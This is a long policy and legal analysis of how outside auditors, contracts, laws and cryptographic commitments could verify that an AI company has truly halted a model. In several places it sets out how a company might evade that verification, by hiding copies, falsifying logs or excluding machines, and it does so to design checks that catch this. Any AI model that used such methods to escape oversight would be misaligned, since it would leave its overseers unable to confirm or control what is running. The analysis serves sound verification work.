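More AI companies are due to have outside auditors soon. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, though federal legislation might follow (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). It set no penalties or timetable (Stan, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, 2026).

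In December, the six companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). They set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

These auditors will assess safety controls, and a company would have to engage them separately to check a halt, though they would already be familiar with its systems. Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed to the accord, but did not sign it. Both run Anthropic's models or rent machines to it, so an auditor that Anthropic hires under the accord may not have access to some of the data centres where Claude runs. Nvidia, which might verify other companies' halts, did sign, so it will have an outside auditor too.

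The signatories have a lot of freedom in choosing their auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. For example, an evaluator might have helped design the controls it was reviewing. The article discloses that Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter rules. The objection is still sound, and Krywko, who has no such interest, also found that no standard exists for a rigorous AI audit.

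Accreditation would deal with part of this. National accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in Britain and ANAB in the United States, check that auditing firms are competent and impartial, and can withdraw accreditation. They accredit firms for particular kinds of work. For AI, the main standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems, including policies, responsibilities and risk assessments. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for the firms that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, including what their auditors must know about AI.

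A firm that meets ISO/IEC 42006 has shown that it can judge how a company manages AI. Finding one copy of a model among 100,000 accelerators is a different skill, and a company could deserve its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate while secretly running a halted model. ISO/IEC 17029, a general standard for bodies that verify claims, looks like a better starting point, but somebody would have to write the technical requirements for a halt.

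Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for auditors of the most advanced AI companies, with several tiers and endorsements for specialities. They also want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit American public companies. The government would approve this body's standards, and the body could revoke a firm's accreditation. An endorsement in accounting for computing power would suit auditors who verify a halt.

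Training enough auditors could take longer than writing the rules. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. Auditing a halt requires a narrower mix, mostly data-centre engineers, security specialists and forensic accountants, many of whom already work in other industries.

Existing products also run on a slower schedule than a short halt would require. Desai praises a joint offering from the AICPA, the American accountants' institute, and AIUC, an AI insurance company, which combines an examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. A 30-day halt could begin and end between two tests.

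### Who pays the auditor

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor that reports bad news may lose a client. In a halt, a contract worth several million dollars a year might keep a small audit firm in business but would be a minor expense for the AI company.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties to the company they audit and avoid depending on one client for too much of their income. They also propose standard contract terms, which would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period for people moving between auditing and the industry. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company has to pay for the audit.

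Anthropic has adopted some of this for its own evaluators, who should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Bot Mutiny reports that METR accepted no payment for its eleven-week study, only free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. But an unpaid evaluator still depends on the company for access. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR could no longer examine the company's systems or publish further assessments of them.

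The relying party could pay the auditor instead, which would be fairly easy for a government. If a competitor paid, the auditor would have a reason to find a breach, and the halting company would worry about who might learn its secrets. Two companies that halted together could each appoint an auditor and require both to sign every report, though a disagreement between the auditors would leave it unclear whether the halt was real.

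A common fund may work better. Before the halt, the participating companies would pay into it by an agreed formula, and an independent body would choose the auditors and set their fees. No company could then replace an auditor it disliked. The fees should cover the whole halt and be the same whatever the auditors find, because an auditor whose pay stops when the halt collapses has a reason to keep quiet about a breach.

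## Contractual rights to inspect

A verifier needs permission to inspect machines and records that belong to someone else, regardless of who pays it. A contract can give that permission, and a law or court order can compel it. AI companies already have contracts with their cloud providers and chip suppliers, but the parties wrote them for other purposes. Most let the customer check on the supplier but allow the supplier to investigate the customer only in narrow circumstances.

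### Cloud contracts

AWS's standard customer agreement, last updated on 1 June 2026, bars AWS from accessing or using a customer's content "except as necessary to maintain or provide the Services" or to comply with the law or a binding government order. Model weights that a tenant loads onto a rented machine would almost certainly count as content. AWS's service terms of 11 May 2026 exclude the labels that a tenant attaches to its machines, so AWS can read them without violating that restriction. An honest tenant might well put the model's name in these labels, but a tenant hiding the model would not.

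AWS's power to investigate customers comes mainly from its acceptable use policy, dated 1 July 2021. AWS writes that it "may investigate any suspected violation of this Policy" and may then remove or disable the offending material. The policy prohibits fraud, incitement to violence, breaking into computers, spam and similar abuses, but does not list breaking a voluntary promise to halt a model. If a government had ordered the halt, running the model would probably count as illegal activity, which the policy does prohibit.

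The service terms also require customers to provide information that AWS reasonably requests "to verify your compliance with the Agreement". This is the closest the standard terms come to a right to audit a customer. It doesn't currently help verify a halt, because the agreement contains no promise to halt. If AWS and the halting company added one, AWS could request evidence under this existing term.

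AWS can cut off a customer more easily than it can inspect one. It may suspend service immediately upon notice if it reasonably determines that the customer's use poses a security risk, could expose AWS to liability or materially breaches the agreement. It may also terminate the agreement to comply with "requests of governmental entities", even if those requests are not orders.

Customers have broader rights to inspect AWS, though they exercise them mostly by reading reports. For example, an addendum of 5 December 2025 covers AWS's European Sovereign Cloud, a separate service that staff in the EU operate (AWS, 2025). Under the addendum, AWS chooses and pays outside auditors to check its security at least once a year. Customers exercise their right to audit how AWS protects personal data by instructing AWS to have this audit done. If a customer asks for a different inspection and AWS refuses,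 the customer may end the contract.

These audits cover the provider's own security, so they would not show which models its tenants run. They are also slow for a short halt. AWS releases its main audit reports about six weeks after the period they cover, by which time a 30-day halt would be over.

Under their terms for Azure and Google Cloud, Microsoft and Google both offer customers outside auditors' reports first and consider a customer's own audit under certain conditions. Both can also suspend customers who break their use policies.

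Banks get broader inspection rights because the law requires it. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, a bank's contract for a critical cloud service must let the bank, an auditor it appoints and its regulator inspect the provider. This gives the regulator a right under a contract it did not sign. Legislators could do the same for a halt by requiring AI companies to include a regulator's right of inspection in every contract for computing power.

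A rival has no comparable right to inspect. A contract normally gives rights only to the parties that made it, although courts make an exception when those parties meant to benefit an outsider. AWS's agreement excludes such outside beneficiaries for almost every purpose. If Anthropic promised AWS that it would halt a model and then broke the promise, AWS could complain, but OpenAI could neither complain nor demand AWS's records.

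The largest AI companies negotiate their own cloud contracts, which are mostly secret and may differ from the standard terms. A rival can't rely on a clause it has never seen, so it would have to ask the halting company for the wording or for a new agreement.

### Chip makers' contracts

A company that buys accelerators owns them, so the chip maker keeps fewer rights over them than a cloud provider has over machines it rents out. The maker's main remaining control is the licence for the software the chip needs, which can restrict how owners use the chip. Since 2017, for example, Nvidia's licence for its gaming-chip drivers has barred most use in data centres.

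Licences for business software often let the seller audit the customer as well. The seller usually wants to know whether the customer has paid for every copy, so its auditor counts installations. That count could help check a compute inventory, but it would not show which model was running.

Manufacturers' contracts with distributors commonly include a right to examine sales records, which could help a verifier trace chips to their first buyers. The right usually doesn't extend to the distributor's customers, because they have no contract with the manufacturer. When Megaspeed would not let Nvidia look in all its boxes, Nvidia's main remedy was to stop selling to it.

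The US Commerce Department, not the chip maker, carries out official end-use checks on exported chips. Its officials can visit a buyer before granting a licence or after delivery, to confirm that the chips are where the exporter said and that the declared buyer is using them. These visits require the host government's cooperation and, in China, the commerce ministry's agreement. Like the location checks proposed in the Chip Security Act, they don't cover chips that stay in the United States and can't identify which AI model the chips are running.

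### Inspection under a law or court order

One of the broadest rights to inspect a software company came out of the US government's antitrust case against Microsoft. A technical committee of three software experts monitored whether Microsoft complied with the 2002 final judgment. The government chose one member, Microsoft chose another, and those two chose the third. Microsoft paid for all three. The committee could read Microsoft's source code, interview its employees and inspect its documents and equipment. It reported to the government every six months, and immediately if it found a violation.

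This way of choosing the members would suit a halt, because neither side has to accept a panel that the other controls. The access was also close to what an auditor would need for the company-wide claim. But the government got this access only after four years of litigation, and it could not use the committee's findings as evidence in court, so it had to prove a violation again by other means if it wanted to punish it. The judgment expired in May 2011, after the court extended parts of it because Microsoft was late to produce adequate technical documents for other companies.

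The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, has ordered companies to delete models, a stronger step than halting them. In 2021 it required Everalbum, the maker of a photo-storage app, to destroy face-recognition models trained on users' photos and to confirm this in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. Its 2023 settlement with Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, also required the deletion of models and provided for outside assessors, but their task was to review the company's information security. The FTC did not assign an outsider to confirm the deletion in either case.

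Under the FTC's standard order, its own staff can demand records, interview employees and pose as customers. Posing as customers is a good way to test whether a company has secretly kept serving a model. The orders normally last twenty years, but each binds only the company it names.

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from any company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe. If the documents are insufficient, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk, it can evaluate the model through its API or by other technical means, including access to source code, and can appoint independent experts to do so. It can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could begin to enforce these rules in August 2026.

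The Commission may use these powers to check duties under the Act or to investigate risks, so they don't cover a promise to a competitor. If it ordered a company to withdraw a model, it could reasonably demand evidence that the company had done so. But the order would concern the European market, so the Commission would have little basis for asking whether engineers in California still used the model internally, which a rival might care about most.

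The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft dated 2 June, includes a section on independent verification. Licensed organisations would audit the developers of the most advanced models and judge whether their plans for managing catastrophic risk were adequate. A federal centre would analyse the reports. The draft would also protect whistleblowers.

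Two of the draft's definitions would cause problems if used for a halt. The draft defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a company could stop deploying a model and still use it internally. It also defines a model as a particular set of weights, which, read literally, has the same weakness as defining the halted model by its hash.

| Source of the right | Who inspects | What it could show about a halt | Status |
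|---|---|---|---|
| US judgment against Microsoft | Three-member technical committee | A similar order could cover code, staff and premises | Expired in 2011 |
| FTC deletion orders | FTC staff; assessors for information security | Whether a company still has a model that its own order covers | In force for the companies named |
| EU AI Act | European Commission and experts it appoints | Whether a model the Commission restricted is still on the European market | In force |
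| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | Banks, their auditors and regulators | Nothing directly, but it is a precedent for inspection clauses | In force |
| Great American AI Act | Licensed verification organisations | Possibly whether a company follows its own safety plan | Discussion draft |

None of the inspection rights currently in force would let a government confirm a voluntary halt across a whole company, or let a rival confirm any part of one.

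### The Pentagon's certificates of non-use

In 2026 the US Defense Department required its contractors to certify that they had stopped using Anthropic's products. The contractors faced the problem of proving that certain models were absent from their systems, which is similar to verifying a service halt, although in this case customers were giving up a supplier.

The demand followed a dispute over Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. On 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The department later narrowed the ban to work on defence contracts (Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026)). A memo of 6 March gave military commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products (CBS News's *Internal Pentagon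 memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*). Contractors had to certify full compliance by the same deadline, though the department might grant exemptions (The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026)).

The department reissued the memo in April and moved the deadline from 2 September to 29 September. The Air Force Research Laboratory told its own contractors to report every use by 1 August and finish removal by 1 September.

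Contractors reported their own compliance through an online form. Many could not easily tell whether they were complying, because software companies build on one another's products and a user may not know that an application sends requests to Claude. An AI company checking its own halt would know its systems better, but it could have the same trouble with tools it buys from others.

The certificates also varied a lot. Mayer Brown's *DoW’s Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026), a law firm's note to contractors, reports that different offices of the same agency sent out certificates with different wording, deadlines and scopes. One form was so badly drafted that a contractor could arguably tick either box. Large contractors wrote their own versions for their subcontractors. Some of these offered a choice between certifying that a comprehensive audit had found no Anthropic products and attaching a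 plan to remove them by a fixed date. It would be hard to draw an overall conclusion from such certificates, since two firms could sign in good faith and mean different things.

The law against lying to the federal government, which many of the questionnaires cited, gave the certificates some force. Neither Breaking Defense nor Mayer Brown mentions inspectors visiting contractors to check the answers. The threat of prosecution probably makes managers more careful, but it does little about uses they haven't noticed.

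The procurement rules behind the ban are better designed. According to Mayer Brown's *Pentagon Designates Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a contractor that finds a prohibited product has three business days to report it and ten to submit a plan for dealing with it. The same duties apply to subcontractors at every tier, so a contractor can't escape them by moving the work to another firm.

Anthropic challenged the ban in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In August a judge in San Francisco struck down one of the designations as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, four days before the deadline, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). Anthropic asked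 for a rehearing on 13 October. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted that the full court would probably agree to it. The litigation is about whether the Pentagon could impose the ban, so it will not establish whether the contractors' certificates were true.

The appeals court's reasoning could also discourage halts. The majority took seriously Hegseth's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. A company that halted a model the armed forces relied on might expect the Pentagon to call it a supply-chain risk too. It would want to notify the Pentagon or negotiate an exemption before signing anything.

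### A clause for a halt

The draft below is a plain-language illustration. The halting company, the relying party and the verifier would all sign the agreement containing it, which would give the relying party rights of its own. If the relying party is a rival, it could sign only if competition law allows it. The halting company would also put matching terms in its contracts with cloud providers.

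1. During the halt, the company will not run the named model, or any model made from its weights, for anyone, including its own staff. It will not pay or ask others to do so. A schedule lists any exempt users, with a limit and an end date for each.
2. The verifier may inspect every site and cloud account where the company can use accelerators. The company will obtain the same access from its subcontractors, its cloud providers and anyone to whom it has supplied the weights.
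3. From 30 days before the halt until a year after it, the company and its suppliers will keep their compute inventories, workload logs, invoices and records of access to the weights.
4. The verifier may arrive without notice, must be able to enter within an hour, and may choose which machines to examine and which staff to interview alone.
5. The verifier will send the relying party a statement in agreed wording every week, and will report a breach within one day. The company will receive a copy but may not delay or change it.
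6. The halt runs between two stated dates. Only a document signed by all parties can extend it or alter these terms.
7. If the company breaks the halt or refuses access, it will pay a stated sum for each day, and the relying party may resume any service it halted in return.

The first item prevents the company from renaming the model or moving it to a partner. The company would probably ask for a list of named models instead, so it could still sell a new product built on the old weights. A relying party could accept such a list only if it came with training records for each new product.

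Access to every site matters because a company could otherwise move the model to a building the verifier can't enter. But a company that rents space from Amazon can't promise access to Amazon's data centres, and Amazon would be reluctant to let an outsider into buildings that serve thousands of customers. A reasonable compromise is for the verifier to inspect clusters used only by the halting company, and for the provider's own auditor to examine the shared ones.

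Marketplaces may owe their own customers notice before they withdraw a model. AWS promises twelve months' notice before it discontinues a "material functionality" of a service its customers use, with exceptions for emergencies and legal requirements. It is unclear whether one model on Bedrock would count as a material functionality, or whether a voluntary halt would qualify as an emergency. The company should settle this with AWS before it promises anyone a date for the halt.

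The duty to keep records has to start before the halt because systems routinely delete old data. Amazon keeps the prompts and answers of some models for at most 30 days, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, so evidence from the first day of a longer halt could disappear before anyone asked for it. Companies would object to storing customers' conversations for a year, but for most purposes they could keep only the time, account, model and number of tokens.

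The parties are likely to argue most over unannounced access. Surprise visits are meant to leave the company no time to clear a model from memory, but any visitor could steal the weights, which may be the most valuable thing the company owns. The parties could agree in advance on a short list of vetted inspectors, who would use the company's equipment and take no copies. Only the time of the visit would be secret. Suppliers have obtained quick access before. When AWS installs its own servers in a customer's building under its Outposts service, the customer must give AWS staff "prompt and reasonable access" to inspect them, and can't make the staff sign anything first.

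The verifier reports directly to the relying party so that the company can't suppress an unfavorable finding, as it could if it had a veto like Anthropic's over METR's October review. The company would want the verifier's statement to reveal as little as possible to a competitor, which is one reason to settle the wording in advance. The company would also need some suppliers' consent to the statement. AWS's standard agreement, for example, bars customers from making public statements about their use of its services.

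Fixed dates protect both sides. The Pentagon's deadline moved by almost four weeks when an official reissued a memo, and AWS can change its standard agreement by posting a new version on its website. A halting company would resist any wording that let a rival prolong the halt. It might also ask to leave early if the rival broke its own promises, which seems fair when the two halts depend on each other.

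To deter cheating, the payment has to exceed the gain from a secret breach divided by the chance of detection. If serving a few large customers in secret would earn $60 million during the halt, and the verifier had a 20 per cent chance of finding out, the payment would have to exceed $300 million.

American courts might not enforce a sum that large. They generally uphold an agreed payment for breach of contract if it is a reasonable forecast of the other side's loss, but not if it is meant to punish. The rival's loss might be close to the $60 million of business it missed, which is far less than the payment needed to deter a breach. The right to resume service avoids this problem because the rival can use it without going to court, and it may be the more credible threat. Better detection would also reduce the payment needed, to about $67 million if the chance of discovery were 90 per cent.

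The company would ask for leniency over accidents, such as an engineer loading the wrong file. A workable answer, drawn from the procurement rules, is to waive the payment if the company reports the mistake within three business days and fixes it within ten. A cloud provider would want protection too. AWS's standard agreement limits its liability to what the customer paid for the service in the previous twelve months and excludes lost profits. Under those terms, if a provider wrongly certified a halt, a rival that had stopped its own service would recover none of its lost revenue.

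## Confidentiality and what a verifier may disclose

A verifier with permission to inspect a company's machines may still be unable to tell a rival what it found, because the logs, buildings and models it examines contain secrets belonging to several owners. The halting company can permit disclosure only of its own secrets.

### Whose secrets are at stake

Users' conversations are among the most sensitive records a verifier could come across. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 bars companies that offer communication, storage or computing services to the public from knowingly disclosing what their customers send or store, with some exceptions. One is consent, but it has to come from the right person. If Anthropic rents machines from Amazon, Anthropic is the customer, and its consent would probably be enough for Amazon to hand over what Anthropic keeps there. If a bank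 uses Claude through Bedrock, the bank is Amazon's customer and Anthropic's consent makes no difference. It is less clear who would have to consent before Anthropic could hand over conversations from its own chatbot. Anthropic's own consent may be enough if the law treats it as the recipient of users' messages, but users would have to agree if the law treats it as a service that processes messages for them.

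The Act is much looser about records that don't reveal contents, such as how many accelerators a customer used. A provider may give these to anyone except an American government body, which normally needs the customer's consent or a legal demand such as a subpoena. So the Act would let Amazon tell OpenAI how many accelerator-hours Anthropic used last week, but not volunteer the same figure to the Commerce Department. If Amazon couldn't tell OpenAI, the reason would probably be its contract with Anthropic.

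For users in the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects any information about an identifiable person, which can include account numbers and request times as well as conversations. The AI company can't consent on a user's behalf, but it may share personal data without consent if it has a legitimate interest that the users' own interests don't outweigh, and if it shares no more than it needs to. It would probably find it easier to justify showing an auditor the number of requests per account than a month of transcripts. When a business sends its customers' data through the API, the AI company usually handles the data on that business's instructions, so the business would have to agree. The regulation doesn't cover totals that identify nobody.

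The weights and training methods belong to the halting company, so its consent is enough. Trade secret law, including the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, protects information that is valuable because competitors don't have it, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A company that showed its methods to a verifier without a confidentiality agreement could lose that protection. The agreement would also have to stop the verifier's staff from taking what they learn to the next company they audit. Anthropic gave compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material when it explained in October 2026 why it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work. A verifier can't check the company-wide claim without a compute inventory, which is sensitive in this way. It needs the weights less, because their hash is enough for many checks.

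A verifier visiting a data centre also learns confidential information about the cloud provider, such as where the cameras are, how staff enter the building and which other companies rent space there. Contracts and trade secret law protect this information even if the halting company consents to disclosure. Cloud providers typically show customers their detailed security reports only under a confidentiality agreement, so the halting company couldn't pass one to a rival, even to show that the provider's logs were hard to tamper with.

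Only a government can waive official secrecy. If an intelligence agency uses the model for classified work, anyone who reveals that work without authority may be committing a crime under American law. Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989 covers government contractors as well as officials. The company may not be free to say that the work exists, so the verifier might have to exclude "machines reserved for government use" from its certificate without disclosing how many there are. Anyone relying on the certificate would then be unable to put an upper limit on how much the model was still running. An inspector with a security clearance could check those machines, but could report only what the agency approved.

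### When a government orders the monitoring

A government might try to avoid the problem of consent by ordering cloud providers to monitor their customers. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, argues that the US Constitution would limit such an order. The article is about reporting large training runs, but most of its reasoning would apply to an order to check a service halt. The argument has six premises:

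1. Amazon, Microsoft and Google let customers encrypt their data so that the provider can't read it, and their policies limit when the provider may look.
2. The Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, restricts only the government. But a private company that searches mainly to help the government becomes its agent, and the amendment then applies to the company's search.
3. There is no public sign that cloud providers inspect the models their customers train. If a new law made them start, they could hardly argue that they were doing it for their own business reasons.
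4. Customers who encrypt their data can reasonably expect it to stay private, so looking inside it is a search.
5. Customers have no such protection for facts the provider records in the ordinary course of business, such as how much computing power they bought.
6. The First Amendment, which protects free speech, also limits the government's power to make people speak. The government may require factual, uncontroversial disclosures. It probably can't make a provider write software to get around its own encryption, because code can be a form of speech.

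Lu concludes that a government could safely require providers to report usage figures, but that demanding customers' data or a way around encryption might well be unconstitutional.

The second and third premises rest on cases about images of child sexual abuse. American law requires online services to report such images when they find them, but not to look for them, and several appeals courts have held that services that chose to look were not government agents. In one case, Google had compared the hashes of users' files with those of known images. A cloud provider could similarly search its storage for the hash of a halted model's weights, at least if the customer had not encrypted them. On Lu's reasoning, the provider would probably not be a government agent if it ran the search to enforce its own terms, but it could become one if a law ordered the search. Lu thinks the Commerce Department's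 2024 proposal on training runs would not have made providers government agents, because it required them to report runs they knew about but not to look for others.

Courts have not settled the fourth premise. Lu relies on Supreme Court decisions that protected the contents of mobile phones and the location records they generate. Orin Kerr, a law professor, argued in 2001 that encrypting a message is like translating it into another language, and that translation had never given a message constitutional protection. Lu replies that people can learn a foreign language but can't normally guess an encryption key.

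The claim about software is probably the weakest part of the argument. Apple raised it in 2016, when the FBI wanted the company to write software to unlock an iPhone that a gunman had used. The FBI got into the phone by other means before the courts resolved the question. Some commentators think encryption software performs a function and expresses nothing. Lu answers that a cloud provider's encryption also expresses its public promises about privacy, so a provider forced to break it would have to contradict itself.

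If Lu is right, the usage figures that a government can most easily demand confirm a halt only if the company left its machines idle or gave them back.

A voluntary arrangement avoids most of these difficulties. The government doesn't need a warrant for a search the owner has agreed to, and a provider that signs a contract to report on a customer has chosen to speak. If a private auditor reports to a rival, the government may not be involved.

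But the consent has to be specific. Courts disagree about whether a customer who accepts a service's standard terms has consented to a search. In one case Lu describes, the judge held that a clear warning that the service would help the police was enough, but a passing mention of law enforcement was not. A halt agreement should therefore state what the provider will examine and who will see the results. Consent must also be voluntary. If a government threatened to cancel a company's contracts unless it accepted a monitored halt, the company could later argue that it had no real choice. The company also can't consent for a bank whose prompts are in the logs, because the bank has its own expectation of privacy.

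### Reporting without revealing

A verifier can protect most of these secrets and still give the relying party information it can act on, but the less the verifier reports, the more the relying party has to accept without evidence.

The shortest useful report is a yes-or-no statement, such as "the model did not run on any listed machine in June". Accountants already issue similar reports on cloud security. Their SOC 2 reports describe the auditor's tests and results for a restricted readership, while their shorter SOC 3 reports include the auditor's opinion and can be shared with anyone.

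A rival that is told only that the verifier confirmed a halt has to guess how often the verifier would confirm a false one. Suppose, with invented figures, that the rival starts with an even chance that the halt is real, and that the verifier confirms every real halt. If the rival thinks the verifier would also confirm 30 per cent of false halts, confirmation raises its confidence to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.15), or 77 per cent. If its loss from halting alone would be four times its gain from a joint halt, it would need 80 per cent confidence to halt. If the rival knew that the verifier had read every log and visited every site, it might put the rate of false confirmations at 10 per cent. Confirmation would then raise its confidence to 91 per cent.

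A rival learns more from totals, such as the number of tokens the halted model produced, the number of listed machines and the accelerator-hours that remain unexplained. It can check whether the figures are consistent with each other and with what it knows about the company's size, although it can't see the records behind them. But totals also reveal the company's capacity, and exchanging commercial data with a competitor can raise antitrust problems.

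Reporting use as a percentage would keep a company's total capacity confidential, but rounding can hide a breach. If a company has 100,000 accelerators, six copies of a halted model could run all month on eight accelerators each and still round to zero at the nearest 0.1 per cent. The verifier should therefore give an exact figure for the halted model, which should be zero apart from any exempt use.

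Under another arrangement, a regulator receives the verifier's full report in confidence and announces only whether it accepts the conclusion. American law makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose a company's trade secrets without authority. A rival should trust the regulator's announcement more than a bare yes from the verifier, because someone independent has checked the verifier's work. But the rival then has to trust the regulator to be diligent, and a government that had arranged the halt might prefer not to find fault with it.

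A British parliamentary committee is trying to obtain a report on similar terms. METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research appeared with much of its evidence redacted, and on 27 November 2026 the committee asked Anthropic about the redactions and requested the full version. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, accepted on 4 December that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify, but refused the request because the missing material was commercially sensitive and "could accelerate other AI developers". Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day that this was a reason not to publish the material but did not prevent Anthropic from sharing it with the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

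Byrne has a point, since a confidential copy would help a competitor only if somebody leaked it. But a halting company could refuse in the same way, and a short halt might end before the dispute was settled. The parties should name the regulator and agree on its access before the halt begins.

A company can also commit itself to its records without showing them, by handing over their hashes. The hash does not reveal the record, but if the company later changes the record, the hash will no longer match. Take a cluster of eight machines, with one record per machine for each hour, showing which model the machine ran:

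1. At the end of the hour, the company adds a long random number to each record and computes its hash.
2. It joins the eight hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves four. It repeats this to get two and then one. It sends the last hash, called the root, to the verifier and the rival.
3. A week later, the verifier picks machine 6. The company hands over that machine's record and random number. It adds three hashes: the one for machine 5, the combined one for machines 7 and 8, and the combined one for machines 1 to 4.
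4. The verifier hashes the record for machine 6 and combines the result with the other three hashes in order. If it arrives at the root it received a week earlier, the company has not changed the record since.

A company can store its records in a Merkle tree, with a random number added to each record before it is hashed, and then show one record to the verifier and none to a rival. The company has a limited number of models, so without the random numbers somebody could guess a record and test the guess against its hash. Merkle trees work well for large logs because the company has to supply only about 20 hashes to open one record in a million.

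The company can't rewrite a record once it knows which one the verifier wants to see, but it could have written a false record to begin with. The verifier therefore has to compare the opened records with evidence the company doesn't control, such as the cloud provider's power readings. The verifier could also rerun a sample of the work on the model named in the record and check whether the answers match, but it would then need to see some users' requests.

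Suppose that machine 6 secretly ran the halted model for ten hours, and that the company falsified all ten records. If the verifier opens two of the eight records for each hour, it has a 25 per cent chance each time of picking the false one. If its comparison exposes a false record half the time, the chance of catching the company at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.25 × 0.5)¹⁰

or about 74 per cent. The rival can confirm that each root arrived on time, which is more than it could do with totals. It still has to trust the verifier's comparisons, and a machine missing from the list would have no record to open.

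### Evidence that METR could not share

For its reviews of Anthropic, METR had evidence that the public can't see and so can't check. In October 2026, Jurkovic and colleagues worked from Anthropic's internal risk report, but the company published only a redacted version.

A company that decides what to withhold may well withhold what makes it look bad. A relying party should therefore suspect that any evidence missing from a report on a halt is less favourable than the evidence included, unless the verifier says otherwise. METR's October review had no such gaps, because Anthropic used neither its veto nor its right to redact. Anthropic's comments led only to minor changes that did not affect the conclusions.

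METR has a partial remedy for when a company removes information. In the November review of automated research, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose whether it had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. For its pilot study of four AI companies, METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. A verifier of a halt could likewise report, for example, that the company had removed the names of two sites and that the verifier's conclusion did not depend on them. A rival would then know that something was missing, but would still have to trust the verifier about how much it mattered.

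Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is wary of this kind of trust and argues that safety standards can't develop if people have to rely on opaque judgement. Companies don't make standard claims about risk that an outsider can clearly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Cotra therefore worries that people are talking about "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it.

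This objection is weaker for a service halt. Two auditors with the same reliable logs should agree on whether a named model ran on a named machine in June, because that is a question of fact. Deciding whether an inventory is complete takes more judgement, so the verifier should publish as much of its reasoning about completeness as the owners of the secrets will allow.

### Staff who talk to the verifier

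Some of the best evidence about a halt would come from engineers, who need to know what they may tell an auditor. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not explain in detail what the three had done.

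The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, the three also warned that OpenAI's internal and external statements about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety, and they urged the company to keep its promise to admit outside safety monitors.

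Outsiders can't tell from these statements which account is right. Both could be partly true, because an employee can have permission to talk to an evaluator and still share something the permission doesn't cover. Either way, an engineer who knew about a secret copy of a halted model might now hesitate to mention it to an auditor.

American trade secret law would give that engineer little protection. The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to people who reveal a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law. A company that breaks a voluntary promise to a rival may not have violated any law, and a private auditor is usually neither an official nor a lawyer.

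The halting company could fill this gap by giving all its staff a written release before the halt. The release would name the verifier, list the subjects that staff may discuss and promise not to punish anyone for answering honestly on those subjects. Sensitive details outside the list, such as training methods, would stay confidential. If the company dismissed someone who had spoken to the verifier, it would have to tell the verifier within a day so that the verifier could interview that person again.

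## Antitrust law and agreements to halt

Even if everyone whose secrets are involved gives permission, a verifier that reports to a rival could raise problems under antitrust law. Competitors are supposed to decide independently what to sell, and OpenAI and Anthropic would be deciding together if OpenAI stopped selling a model because Anthropic had promised to stop selling one of its own.

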